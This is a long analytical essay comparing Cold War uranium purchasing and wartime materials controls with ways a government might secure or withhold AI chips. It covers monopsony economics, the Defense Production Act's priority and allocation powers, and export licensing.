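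After the Korean War began, the buyers made a better offer. The agreement of November 1950 covered nearly all the uranium from four producers for periods up to 1964. The United States provided most of the capital for the industry and Britain the rest. South Africa produced little uranium before 1953, but 6,400 tons in 1959. Hansard (1957), the record of the British Parliament, says the last plant opened in 1957 and names the state Atomic Energy Board as the South African party to the arrangement.

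Historians disagree about how much the Americans needed Britain's ties with South Africa. Ritchie Ovendale argued in 1983 that the Americans depended on those ties. Asuelime answers that this was only partly true under Smuts and not true at all after 1948, when the Americans led the negotiations. If so, money did more to secure the uranium than loyalty to the Commonwealth, though the buyers did not offer enough until a war pushed them to.

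### Ore that nobody would sell

Groves (1945), in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, estimated that the countries in the Trust's group controlled 97 percent of the world's uranium output at the time. He ruled out ever controlling all the world's uranium. Sweden had 40 percent of the large, poorer deposits that companies could soon develop, and Russia and Argentina had most of those that might be mined later if cost did not matter.

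He also assumed that a country needed at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium to run an atomic project. Three percent of the roughly 10,000 tons of oxide the army had bought would be about 300 tons. A buyer could therefore buy almost all the uranium and still leave enough for another country to start a programme.

The Soviet Union could get uranium without bidding against the Trust. Groves thought that it could not exploit its own poor ores "unless costs of production are completely disregarded", but a government that badly wanted a bomb could disregard them. The Soviet Union also had access to deposits in countries that its army had occupied. It tested a bomb in 1949, and ten years later the Soviet Union and East Germany were producing an estimated 6,000 tons of uranium a year, compared with 2,300 in the Congo. The Trust's purchases may have delayed the first Soviet bomb by leaving the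 country with worse ore.

Friendly governments also wanted their own supplies. France set up an atomic energy commission in October 1945, and one of its first jobs was to find ore, according to Physics Today's *The secret search for uranium in Cold War Morocco*. That December, Groves warned the policy committee that countries throughout the world were starting to nationalise uranium.

Nationalisation could make the Trust's work easier, because it left one seller with legal control of a country's ore. South Australia took ownership of its uranium in 1945, and in 1952 it and the Australian government agreed to a seven-year contract with Britain and the Agency at cost plus a profit (Johns 2005). But a government that owned its ore could also sell to another buyer. Britain made a separate contract for 4,500 tons of Australian uranium, worth about $100 million, or $11 a pound.

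The catalogue description of Jonathan Helmreich's history, *Gathering rare ores* (1986), calls the Anglo-American effort "dollar diplomacy". Dollars were enough to buy Sengier's stock in 1942, but in later purchases from the Congo, Canada and South Africa, the buyers also had help from governments that controlled the ore under their own laws. They dealt with only one seller in each country, which was a company in the Congo and Canada and a state board in South Africa. The United States, by contrast, had more than nine hundred uranium mines by 1956. If foreign production had been as scattered and foreign governments had been unwilling to restrict sales, the Trust would have had to outbid every other customer at each mine.

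## How much control a buyer's share of the market gives

A government that wanted AI chips today but had no legal power over them would have to outbid the private firms that already buy most of the output. Its influence over the price would depend on its share of all purchases and on how chipmakers and other buyers responded to price changes.

### What one more chip costs a large buyer

Suppose chipmakers sell 100 chips at $100 each, half to the government and half to private firms. Suppose also that for each 1 percent rise in price, chipmakers produce 1.5 percent more chips and private firms buy 1 percent fewer. Economists call these figures the elasticity of supply and the elasticity of demand. The values here are illustrative, not estimates.

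If the government wants more chips, it has to let the price rise. At $101:

1. Chipmakers produce 1.5 more chips.
2. Private firms give up half a chip, which is 1 percent of their 50.
3. The government therefore gets two more chips.
4. It pays about $100 for each of them, plus an extra $1 on each of the 50 chips it was already buying. That $50 works out at $25 for each new chip.

An extra chip thus costs the government about $125, although the price is about $100. A government that weighs cost against benefit stops buying when one more chip is worth $125 to it, which is 25 percent more than the price.

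The same steps work with other numbers. Call the government's share of purchases s, the elasticity of supply e, and the other buyers' elasticity of demand d, written as a positive number. A 1 percent rise in price adds 1 percent to the bill for the share s that the government already buys. It also brings the government extra chips equal to e + (1 − s)d percent of the market. Dividing the added cost by the added chips gives:

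(value of the last unit − price) ÷ price = s ÷ (e + (1 − s)d)

A larger market share widens the gap, because the government pays the higher price on more units. The gap is narrower when suppliers and private buyers respond more strongly to price. If the government buys less to push the price down, suppliers make fewer chips and private firms buy more, which limits how far the price falls.

Blair and Harrison (1991) derive the result with a diagram in *Antitrust Policy and Monopsony*. At each price, they subtract what the smaller buyers would purchase from what sellers would supply. The remainder is the supply available to the dominant buyer. That buyer stops buying when the cost of one more unit, including the price increase on all its other units, equals what the unit is worth to it. Competition economists call the ratio in the formula Blair and Harrison's buying power index.

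The price falls by much less than the gap, because part of the gap comes from the buyer buying less, which makes the last unit it buys worth more to it. The last column of this table compares the price with what it would be if the government ignored its own influence on the price, assuming that the government's demand also has an elasticity of 1.

| Government's share of purchases | Gap between value and price | Resulting fall in price |
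|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 67 percent | 18 percent |
| 50 percent | 25 percent | 5 percent |
| 15 percent | 6 percent | 0.4 percent |
| 2 percent | 0.8 percent | less than 0.01 percent |

A government with half the market has to buy about 16 percent fewer chips to get that 5 percent reduction. Private firms then buy about 5 percent more because the price is lower. So a government that uses its purchasing power to lower the price makes it harder to deny chips to other buyers.

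Blair and Harrison point out that share alone is a poor guide to a buyer's power, because that power also depends heavily on the elasticities. In one of their examples, the crop of durum wheat, the best wheat for macaroni, failed. Competition among macaroni manufacturers for the smaller harvest should have raised the price. Instead, the manufacturers agreed to use a blend with only 50 percent durum, which cut their demand and kept the price where it had been. (A federal court ruled in 1965 that the agreement was illegal.) Farmers could not grow more or less wheat once the season had started, so e was close to zero. The formula then sets no upper limit on the gap for a group that buys the entire supply.

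### Why the Atomic Energy Commission held back so little

The Commission's share of the market was 100 percent until 1966. With an elasticity of supply of 1.5, a sole buyer trying to limit its spending would have stopped buying when the last pound of oxide was worth 67 percent more to it than the price. The Commission does not seem to have limited its purchases in this way in its early years, when its average price was rising.

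The formula describes a buyer who would accept fewer units in exchange for a lower price, but the Commission at first wanted all the uranium it could get.

The formula also describes a buyer who posts one price for all sellers. *“Buyer Power” and Economic Policy* (Noll, 2004) says that buyers with this much power rarely do that, and that in almost all the examples that led to antitrust suits or public debate, the buyer offered long-term contracts that fixed the price and the quantity. The Commission likewise negotiated a separate price with each mill, which gave it less reason to restrict its purchases.

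A buyer's power also depends on how long sellers have to respond. A company that has already opened a mine will often keep digging after a price cut, but a prospector may never start looking. If e was 0.5 over one year and 5 over ten years, the gap for a sole buyer was 200 percent in the short run and 20 percent in the long run. If the Commission had used its short-run power to exploit miners in 1950, it would probably have had less ore in 1955. It deliberately gave up some of that power by guaranteeing prices for years ahead.

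The Commission also got its 100 percent share of the market at almost no cost. Blair and Harrison use the term "natural" monopsony for a buyer who is alone through circumstances beyond its control, such as when nobody else wants the product. The formula takes the buyer's share as given and leaves out the cost of acquiring it, which for AI chips would be most of the total cost.

### The size of private demand for AI chips

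Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, up from $89 billion in the quarter to July and 110 percent more than a year earlier. At that rate, Nvidia sells as much in about two and a half days as the Commission spent on American uranium in 24 years. Adjusted for a roughly tenfold rise in consumer prices since then, the Commission's spending equals about a month of Nvidia's sales.

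Most of the buyers are companies. Hyperscale customers, the firms with the largest data centres, accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. The other $47.5 billion, almost triple the figure a year earlier, came from smaller AI cloud companies, industrial firms and other enterprises. Nvidia expects total revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter, and Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* notes that this forecast includes no sales of data-centre processors to China.

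The buyers' own accounts look similar. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year before, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* cites a slightly lower Financial Times figure for the quarter, $207 billion, and says most of the money went on chips and server sites. It also reports that SpaceX plans to invest $88.1 billion this year and $278 billion in 2027. Bank of America estimates the largest cloud firms' combined capital spending at up to $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

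Governments own a modest and shrinking share of the world's AI computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that governments and universities held about 15 percent of the total performance of large AI systems in 2025, down from about 60 percent in 2019. Companies held about 80 percent in 2025, and the rest had mixed ownership or substantial government funding.

A share of 15 percent would give a gap of 6 percent in the formula, but the right share is probably lower. The 15 percent measures existing machines, while the formula needs the share of current purchases, and private purchases have grown very fast since 2025. The dataset probably understates the private share too, because companies are less likely than public bodies to publish details of their systems. The 15 percent also combines universities with many governments, which would have power as a single buyer only if they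 bought together, as the United States and Britain did when they bought uranium abroad. One government acting alone might have a share nearer 2 percent, which would give a gap of under 1 percent. Public bodies can rent computing power from private cloud companies, but renting makes them customers of the dominant buyers.

The hyperscale companies are much closer to being a dominant buyer. Together they accounted for 56 percent of Nvidia's data-centre sales, which would give a gap of about 29 percent if they acted as one. But they compete for chips, and American antitrust law forbids them to agree on what they will pay. In 1948 the Supreme Court ruled against California sugar refiners who had used a common formula to set the price they paid for sugar beets. Blair and Harrison treat this as the leading case on agreements between buyers.

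A government could try to increase its share by buying more chips. When d is 1, private firms spend the same total whatever the price, because a 1 percent rise in price leads them to buy 1 percent less. To get half the chips, the government would therefore have to spend as much as all private firms combined. At the rate of the October quarter, Nvidia's data-centre sales come to about $430 billion a year, nearly twice the $220 billion that Amazon plans to spend on all its buildings and equipment in 2026.

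That sum would reduce private use by less than half. If e is 1.5, the extra demand raises the price by about 32 percent and output by about 52 percent. The government would own half of this larger supply, and private firms would have only 24 percent fewer chips than before.

### The price of keeping chips from private firms

A government might want to buy chips mainly to keep them from private firms, as the Combined Development Trust did with foreign uranium. The cost of doing so depends heavily on whether factories can expand.

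Suppose private firms buy all 100 chips at $100 each, spending $10,000 a year, and the government wants to halve the firms' use of chips. With d equal to 1, the price has to double to $200 before firms cut their purchases to 50.

If chipmakers can produce only 100 chips, the government has to buy the other 50. It pays 50 × $200 = $10,000, which equals one year of the market's original revenue.

If e is 1.5, doubling the price multiplies output by 2 to the power 1.5, or about 2.83, so chipmakers produce 283 chips. Private firms still want only 50 at that price, so the government has to buy the other 233 to keep the price from falling. It pays 233 × $200 = $46,600, about 4.7 times the original revenue. It spends most of that money on chips that nobody would have made without its purchases.

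This table applies the same calculation to Nvidia's data-centre sales of about $430 billion a year:

| Cut in private purchases | Price needed | Yearly cost if supply is fixed | Yearly cost if e = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.1 times the original | $48 billion | $130 billion |
| 50 percent | Twice the original | $430 billion | $2.0 trillion |
| 90 percent | 10 times the original | $3.9 trillion | $136 trillion |

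Cutting private purchases by 10 percent would be expensive but imaginable. Halving them when supply can grow would cost about 2.7 times what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend on everything they build this year. The cut in the bottom row would cost far more than any government could pay, and the chip industry could not physically expand that much. No amount of spending would achieve complete denial under these assumptions, because some firm is always willing to buy a few chips. The Commission faced no such cost in 1947, because hardly anyone in the United States apart from the potters wanted the uranium it was keeping to itself.

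The figures leave out other chipmakers, such as AMD and Broadcom, whose products the government would also have to buy. They also include some networking equipment and ordinary processors, which the government might not need, so the errors partly offset each other.

The results are very sensitive to d. If private firms respond only half as strongly to price (d = 0.5), the price must quadruple to halve their purchases. The government then pays twice the original revenue if supply is fixed, and 30 times the original revenue if e is 1.5. If d is 2, it pays 0.7 times the original revenue if supply is fixed, and 1.7 times if e is 1.5.

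Recent spending suggests reasons to expect either a low or a high d. In the third quarter of 2025, Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left from their operations after capital spending. A year later they were $45.2 billion short, according to Finance.ua. They borrowed to keep building. Companies that fear falling behind their rivals might pay a higher price for chips and borrow still more, which would put d below 1. But a company that has borrowed all that lenders will provide has a fixed budget, which makes d exactly 1. This spending doesn't establish the value of d, because the companies were responding to expected demand for AI, not to a sudden rise in the price of chips.

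The government would also have to keep buying chips every year. Private firms would keep all the chips they already owned, so halving their new purchases would only gradually reduce the computing power available to them. The government could not rent its chips to private firms without undoing the policy. If it stopped buying after factories had expanded to 283 chips, private firms could soon buy all 283 for about $35 each, almost three times as many chips as before the government began buying.

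### Few sellers and full factories

All these calculations treat chipmakers as many small competitors who accept the market price, but Nvidia is large enough to set its own prices. Its gross margin was 74.8 percent in the October quarter, which means it spent about $25 on the direct costs of its products for every $100 of revenue.

That margin can be used to estimate how much demand responds to price. A seller with market power earns the most when its margin, as a share of the price, equals one divided by the elasticity of demand for its product. If Nvidia sets its prices this way, its customers' elasticity is about 1.3, and a buyer would have to spend 0.8 times the original revenue to halve their purchases if supply is fixed, or 2.8 times if e is 1.5. This estimate is rough at best. Some of Nvidia's customers could switch to another company's chips, so demand for AI chips as a whole is probably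 less responsive than demand for Nvidia's. Nvidia may also charge less than it could to keep customers loyal during a shortage.

A powerful seller does not have to produce more when demand rises. If a government announced that it would buy every chip private firms did not take, Nvidia could raise its price without increasing output, or charge the government more than its other customers. The government would be in a position like the Trust's when it bargained with Union Minière, except that Nvidia would have many other customers.

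When buyers and sellers both have power, the outcome depends on more than the buyer's share. *Welfare Effects of Buyer and Seller Power* (Demirer and Rubens, 2025) models two distortions. A powerful buyer may hold back its purchases to lower the price, or a powerful seller may add its own margin to the one the buyer later charges its customers. The paper shows that which distortion occurs depends on how responsive supply is to price, compared with demand for the buyer's own product. For AI chips, an analyst would therefore also need to know how strongly customers react to the price of AI services.

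A government could not quickly get many more chips made by offering a higher price, because much of the near-term supply is already planned through long-term orders. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia had promised its suppliers $390 billion for parts and production capacity by the end of October, up from $119 billion six months earlier. The latest increase was mostly for memory chips. Nvidia expects to fulfil $69 billion of these commitments by late January 2027 and $203 billion in the year after that.

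So the figures for fixed supply are probably more realistic over a year or two. When supply is fixed, denial costs less, and in theory a small buyer also has more power over price. With e at zero and d at 1, the gap for a government with 15 percent of purchases rises from 6 to 18 percent.

Even that much power depends on the price moving when demand changes. If customers are already waiting for chips at a price Nvidia has set, the next customer in the queue takes any chip the government declines, and the price stays the same. Some signs of shortage appear further along the supply chain. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion, which Fitzgerald attributes to other companies delivering capacity late.

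### Better terms through contracts and subsidies

A government can offer things other than a higher price, and with a good contract it might get more than its share of the market suggests. Noll describes an all-or-nothing offer to a seller with high fixed costs, such as the cost of designing a product. Suppose a chip costs $25 to make and normally sells for $100. A large buyer offers $60 a chip for a big order and says it will otherwise buy nothing. A seller with idle factories earns $35 on every chip by accepting, so it may well agree. Noll also warns that if such deals become common, some sellers won't recover their fixed costs and will leave the market.

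Blair and Harrison explain that if a factory is already half empty, losing a large customer costs the seller the profit on that customer's orders and raises its average cost of supplying everyone else. A seller whose factory is full can replace those orders, so the customer gains no leverage by threatening to leave. If Nvidia can sell a chip to a cloud company for $100, it gives up $40 by selling the same chip to the government for $60.

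Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers could reverse this. If private demand suddenly fell, the company would still owe them hundreds of billions of dollars, and a government with a large, firm order could probably get very good terms. So a government has the most bargaining power in a slump, when chips are also easiest to get.

Subsidies work more slowly. A government could help pay for a chip factory in return for the right to buy part of its output first, much as the Commission advanced money to mills. This could assure the government a supply at a reasonable cost even if it had only a small share of the market. But a new factory increases the total number of chips, and private firms would buy whatever the government did not want.

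A government could instead pay chipmakers to sell less to private customers. Suppose Nvidia agreed to halve its private data-centre sales. If rival chipmakers filled the whole gap, the price would not change, and Nvidia would lose up to $161 billion a year in gross profit at its present margin. The government would have to cover this loss, and private firms would have as many chips as before. If no rival could fill the gap and d was 1, the price would double, so Nvidia would earn the same revenue from half as many chips and need no compensation.

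The government would therefore pay the most when the agreement was least effective. For the agreement to work, the government would have to sign up every significant chipmaker, including foreign ones, and each would have a reason to refuse because it could then take customers from those that signed. The Commission's mill contracts had the same weakness, but it mattered little while there were no private buyers for uranium.

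## Priority orders and requisition when private demand is strong

A government can use the law to get its own chip orders filled first, rather than outbidding private firms. The Atomic Energy Commission had little need of this power over American uranium because no other buyers were competing for it. The Second World War is a better test of the power because the armed forces wanted the same steel, copper and aluminium as the makers of cars, stoves and plumbing.

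### How preference ratings lost their force

The War Production Board, which directed American war industry from 1942, relied at first on priority orders, which legally required suppliers to fill certain orders before others. Officials gave each approved order a preference rating. Suppliers had to fill higher-rated orders first and unrated orders last. A manufacturer could usually pass its rating on to its own suppliers, so a company with a rated order for trucks could place a rated order for steel.

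Priority ratings could cover new plumbing, heating and domestic cooking equipment as well as weapons. By June 1943, the War Production Board had 12 regional and 126 district offices that could rate orders for such equipment.

A rating gave a customer a place in the queue but did not guarantee any metal. Suppose a mill can make 100 tons of steel a month. If 60 tons of its orders have the top rating, those customers get all their steel and everyone else shares the other 40 tons. But if officials give the top rating to 150 tons of orders, a third of that steel will not arrive on time, and the mill cannot tell from the ratings which orders matter least.

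Officials could create a higher rating for the most urgent orders, but then other customers wanted it too. By 1942 so many orders had the A-1-a rating, once the highest, that officials added an AA series above it and an AAA rating above that for emergencies.

Ratings could also leave factories with enough of one material but too little of another. Suppose each machine needs one ton of steel and 200 pounds of copper, and the mills can supply enough of both for 100 machines. Two factories with equal ratings each order materials for 100 machines. If one factory is first in line for steel and the other for copper, the first gets all the steel, the second gets all the copper, and neither can finish a machine.

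Companies also had a reason to order early and hoard, so the government had to limit stocks as well. The regulations listed in the Civilian Production Administration's *Products & Priorities* (1945) include a restriction on ordering more than a company needed.

### The Controlled Materials Plan

The Board announced a replacement, the Controlled Materials Plan, in November 1942 and put it fully into effect in July 1943. To buy steel, copper or aluminium under the plan, a company needed an allotment, which was permission to buy a stated quantity in a particular quarter. The Board tried to keep total allotments within what the mills could produce, so a company with an allotment could expect to get its metal.

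The plan worked in five steps:

1. The Army, the Navy and other large claimants, including an office for civilian needs, estimated how much metal their programmes required.
2. The Board compared the total with expected production and reduced the claims to fit.
3. Each claimant divided its share among its main contractors.
4. The contractors kept what they needed and passed the rest to their subcontractors.
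5. Each company put its allotment number on its orders to the mills.

For standard parts that went to many different customers, the Board gave allotments directly to the manufacturers.

Suppose the Army wants 1,000 trucks, but the Board can spare only 80 percent of the steel for them. With invented quantities, the allotment might look like this:

| | Steel (tons) | Copper (tons) | Aluminium (tons) |
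|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for 1,000 trucks | 3,000 | 50 | 25 |
| Allotted for 800 trucks | 2,400 | 40 | 20 |
| Kept by the truck company | 1,500 | 10 | 5 |
| Passed to engine and axle makers | 900 | 30 | 15 |

The Board cuts the copper and aluminium along with the steel, because the metal for the other 200 trucks would otherwise go unused. Another manufacturer can use the 10 tons of copper this saves.

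The government rationed sugar to shoppers in a similar way. According to the Office of War Information's *Victory* (1943), one ration stamp let a shopper buy five pounds of sugar between 16 March and the end of May. A shopper could not get more by arriving early or offering the grocer more money.

Historians generally credit the plan with ending the scramble for metal. Its timing was also somewhat lucky, because new plants were greatly increasing the supply of aluminium by 1943.

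The government could also use allocation, the official division of a scarce good among users, to keep materials from particular industries. In December 1945, months after the war ended, it still prohibited the use of tin in a list of products and decided who could receive the metal. The wartime order that stopped potters from getting uranium was part of the same series.

Such restrictions took many investigators to enforce when private demand was strong. In early 1943 the Office of Price Administration assigned nearly 1,500 investigators, more than half its enforcement staff, to the black market in meat. In three weeks the authorities arrested, indicted or took to court 420 firms and individuals. The Commission never needed enforcement on that scale to keep concentrate from American companies.

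### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, early in the Korean War, and the government used it to revive the Controlled Materials Plan the following year. Section 101 of the Act lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities, and require companies to accept and fill defence orders before others.

To issue a priority order, the President only has to consider it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". Presidents have interpreted national defence broadly. The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists baby formula deliveries among the Act's uses. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have come to use the law as a general tool for intervening in the economy.

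To control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the President must also find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without disrupting that market enough to cause "appreciable hardship". The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes these two findings as a condition for using any of the section 101 powers, but section 101(b) requires them only for control of general distribution. The government can therefore issue an ordinary priority order without them.

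A rated order is a contract that carries such a priority. The Commerce Department's rules for most industrial goods have only two ratings, DO and the higher DX, which officials reserve for the most urgent programmes. This makes it easier to avoid the wartime inflation of ratings, as long as officials use DX sparingly.

Suppose a chip company has promised its whole output for March to a cloud company when a DO-rated order arrives for delivery that month:

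1. The company must accept the order if it normally sells that product and can deliver on time. If it cannot meet the date, it has to offer the earliest date it can.
2. It delays the cloud company's order as far as necessary.
3. It passes the rating to its American suppliers for the parts it needs.
4. It charges no more than it would charge for a comparable unrated order.

A supplier can refuse a rated order if the buyer will not meet its usual terms, and the wartime rules had a similar exception. A supplier can also refuse to provide something it does not normally sell, or something it makes only for itself and has not sold in the past two years. A cloud company that designs chips only for its own data centres might therefore be able to refuse an order for them.

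The Act also authorises loans, purchases and subsidies to increase production, but its budget is small compared with the chip market. By law, its fund can carry over at most $750 million each year, equal to about 15 hours of Nvidia's data-centre sales. The Defense Department has requested much more for fiscal 2027, about $30.4 billion in total funding under the Act.

### Who pays when the government goes first

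A rated order compels a company to sell, but the government still pays for the goods, so Nvidia would lose little on the sale itself. Most of the burden would fall on the customers who had to wait.

Those customers probably could not recover their losses. The Act protects companies from damages when they break other contracts to comply with it. The Supreme Court rejected a similar claim against the government in *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923). Omnia had a valuable contract to buy steel plate below the market price, but the government requisitioned the steelmaker's output during the First World War. The Court held that the government had frustrated Omnia's contract without taking it, so the government owed Omnia nothing.

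Requisition would let the government take chips that their owner did not want to sell at all. The original Defense Production Act included this power, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Congress let the Act's price-control power expire the same year.

Narrower powers to seize property survive in other laws. For example, the President can take over a plant whose owner refuses certain compulsory orders for the armed forces. Such seizures require authority from Congress. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, but he did not rely on any law authorizing the seizure, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had exceeded his powers.

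Even with a new law, the government would have to pay just compensation for chips it took. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court applied this rule to a programme that made farmers give up part of their raisin crop. Because the government would have to pay market value, requisition would save it little money. A tenth of Nvidia's yearly data-centre output would cost about $43 billion.

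Forbidding private firms to use a good may cost the government much less than taking it. In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered most gold mines to close, hoping their workers would move to mines producing more useful metals. The owners demanded compensation, but the Supreme Court ruled against them in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), because the government had not taken over the mines or used them. The Court gave much weight to wartime conditions, so a government that restricted private use of chips in peacetime might not get the same result.

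| Power | What happens to the chips | What the government pays | Effect on other buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority order | The company sells them to the government first | The regular price | They wait for what is left |
| Allocation | The company sells them as the government directs | Nothing, except for chips it buys | They may get a limited amount or none |
| Requisition | The government takes ownership | Just compensation | They lose whatever the government takes |

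### The law's expiry date

Most of the Defense Production Act is temporary. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals since 1950, with lapses in 1990–91 and from October to November 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), Congress ended the second lapse by extending the Act to 30 January 2026. Congress then extended it to 30 September in the annual defence law.

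Section 2004 of a temporary spending bill, H.R. 6500, contains the latest extension of the Defense Production Act, which runs to 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). President Trump signed the bill on 2 September, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). If the Act lapses again, the President will lose the power to issue new rated orders under section 101, but the protection from damages claims has no expiry date.

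A longer renewal was still uncertain in the autumn. H.R. 7688 would extend the Act to September 2031, and a House committee approved it by 41 votes to none in April, but nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate by mid-August. In late October, Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) predicted that Congress would either pass a large year-end package or extend some expiring laws for a few more months. The annual defence bill could also carry a renewal, but in mid-November Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described that bill's future as uncertain.

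H.R. 7688 would also let the President use the section 101 powers only during a national emergency he had declared, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. This might not restrain him much, since he decides whether to declare a national emergency. A time limit would matter more. Under the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), he could control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market for only one year, plus up to 180 days if he reported to Congress that national defence required it. The House Rules Committee (2026) published the same limit in June as a proposed amendment to the defence bill.

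### The Act and AI companies

The government has already used the Defense Production Act to get information from AI companies. In January 2024 the Biden administration was about to require them to report safety test results (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). The requirement relied on the Act's power to collect information about industry and did not control which customers the companies supplied. President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025.

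In November 2026, officials reportedly considered using the Act to pressure Nvidia. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Bericht*, company co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November amid a scandal, and the board reinstated him on 23 November. Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026) reports that Trump publicly called for Huang's return before the reinstatement.

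The Washington Post then reported, citing three unnamed people, that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy had discussed using the Act as leverage. An unnamed Pentagon official said the conversations never happened. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*, which summarises the Post's report, it is unclear whether anyone passed the idea on to Nvidia, and the board did not see the discussions as a threat.

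The Act does not let a president choose a company's chief executive. One of the Post's sources suggested the government could instead make Nvidia shift more production to military projects. Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia* adds that this would have limited Nvidia's ability to sell its products at a profit.

That probably overstates the threat, at least for rated orders for chips that Nvidia already sells. The government would have to pay the regular price, or about $4.3 billion for each 1 percent of Nvidia's yearly data-centre sales. Nvidia would suffer more if the orders delayed deliveries to its largest customers or diverted its engineers. It could also argue in court that an order meant to influence its board did nothing for national defence, although courts often defer to presidents on such questions.

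### A rated order for chips made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs its AI chips, but the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of them, mainly in Taiwan. Suppose Nvidia expects 100 chips from TSMC next quarter and has promised all of them to cloud companies. If it receives a rated order for 10, it must fill that order first, leaving 90 for the cloud companies.

A rated order would mainly save the government time. It would get the government a chip that Nvidia had already promised to another customer, which a higher bid might not do. The government would still pay about the same price as other customers.

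A rated order could not make TSMC's factories in Taiwan produce more chips. Nvidia could use the production capacity it had already reserved there, but American law would not require TSMC to put the order ahead of another customer's. If a blockade stopped shipments, the government would have first claim on Nvidia's remaining stock. To get more chips from Taiwan, the government would need help from Taiwanese officials, much as the Combined Development Trust needed Belgian officials to control ore in the Congo.

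TSMC's factory in Arizona is subject to American law, so a rated order could move a customer to the front of the queue there. That would help less if the chips then had to go abroad for packaging, the step that connects a processor to its memory.

Memory shortages could limit production of AI processors, as copper shortages did for wartime factories. South Korean companies make most of the very fast memory chips that these processors need. A rated order for processors would achieve little if the memory did not arrive. Officials would have to plan for both, as the Controlled Materials Plan did for steel and copper.

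The government might get computing power faster by using chips already in American data centres. Because the Act covers services, a rated order could require a cloud company to run the government's work before its other customers'. A disruption in Taiwan would not immediately affect such an order.

A priority order can therefore secure chips for the government, up to the limit of what companies can deliver, but it does little to deny them to others. The Trump administration has requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Even if the government spent all of it on Nvidia's products in one year, private customers would get about 89 percent of the company's data-centre output. They would probably get more, because some of the money would go to buildings and power.

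### Using allocation to keep chips from private firms

Through allocation, the President could limit how many of the 100 chips each cloud company received, or give one company none. Unlike a government trying to outbid private firms, he would not have to buy the chips.

The government has already used the Act to restrict sales. In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the Act's allocation power to stop exporters from sending certain respirators, masks and gloves abroad without its approval.

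Chips would be easier to allocate than many goods, because a few companies design most of them. But AI chips, unlike tons of copper, differ greatly in performance, so companies could respond to a limit on the number of chips by buying faster ones. To prevent this, officials would need to measure computing power and update the limits as new chips appeared.

The required findings are a bigger obstacle. The President could probably show that advanced chips are scarce and essential to defence, but he would also have to find that the government could not meet its own need for chips without causing serious hardship in the civilian market. That finding would be hard to make if the government wanted only a tenth of the chips and could get them through rated orders.

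The findings fit even less well if the government mainly wants to stop private companies from training dangerous AI systems. The second finding concerns defence needs for the material itself, and a government trying to prevent private training may not need more chips. A president could claim a large military need to justify the restriction, and a court might accept his judgment, but he would be stretching a law meant for dividing scarce supplies.

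Chipmakers could also agree to restrict sales. The Act protects companies from antitrust claims when they carry out approved voluntary agreements for national defence, and this provision does not expire. In June 2026 Trump called for such agreements to increase weapons supplies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Taps Defense Act to Boost Stockpiles Worn by Iran War* (2026). But each chipmaker would have a reason to stay out of the agreement and take its rivals' customers.

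An allocation of new chips would also leave companies free to use those they already owned, unless the President allocated computing services as well. Under H.R. 7688, either kind of control over the civilian market could last at most about eighteen months.

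## Licensing who may hold, transfer and use AI chips

A government has to require a license to hold AI chips if it wants to keep them from certain companies for longer than an allocation could last, or for reasons other than its own need for chips.

The United States already licenses exports of advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that handles most export licences, can stop a foreign company from getting a chip however much the company offers, but it cannot block domestic sales, such as Nvidia selling the same chip to a data centre in Texas.

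### What the export rules cover

In October 2022 the Biden administration began to require licences for selling certain advanced chips to China. By the autumn of 2026 these controls covered about forty countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). They also applied to any company, wherever it operated, if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A seller therefore needed a licence to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany, but not to supply a German-owned company there.

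A BIS rule in force since 19 November 2026 extended the licence requirement for chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. Companies with American headquarters can still receive chips in these five countries without a licence if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Most shipments to the United Arab Emirates need a licence, but BIS presumes that it will grant one.

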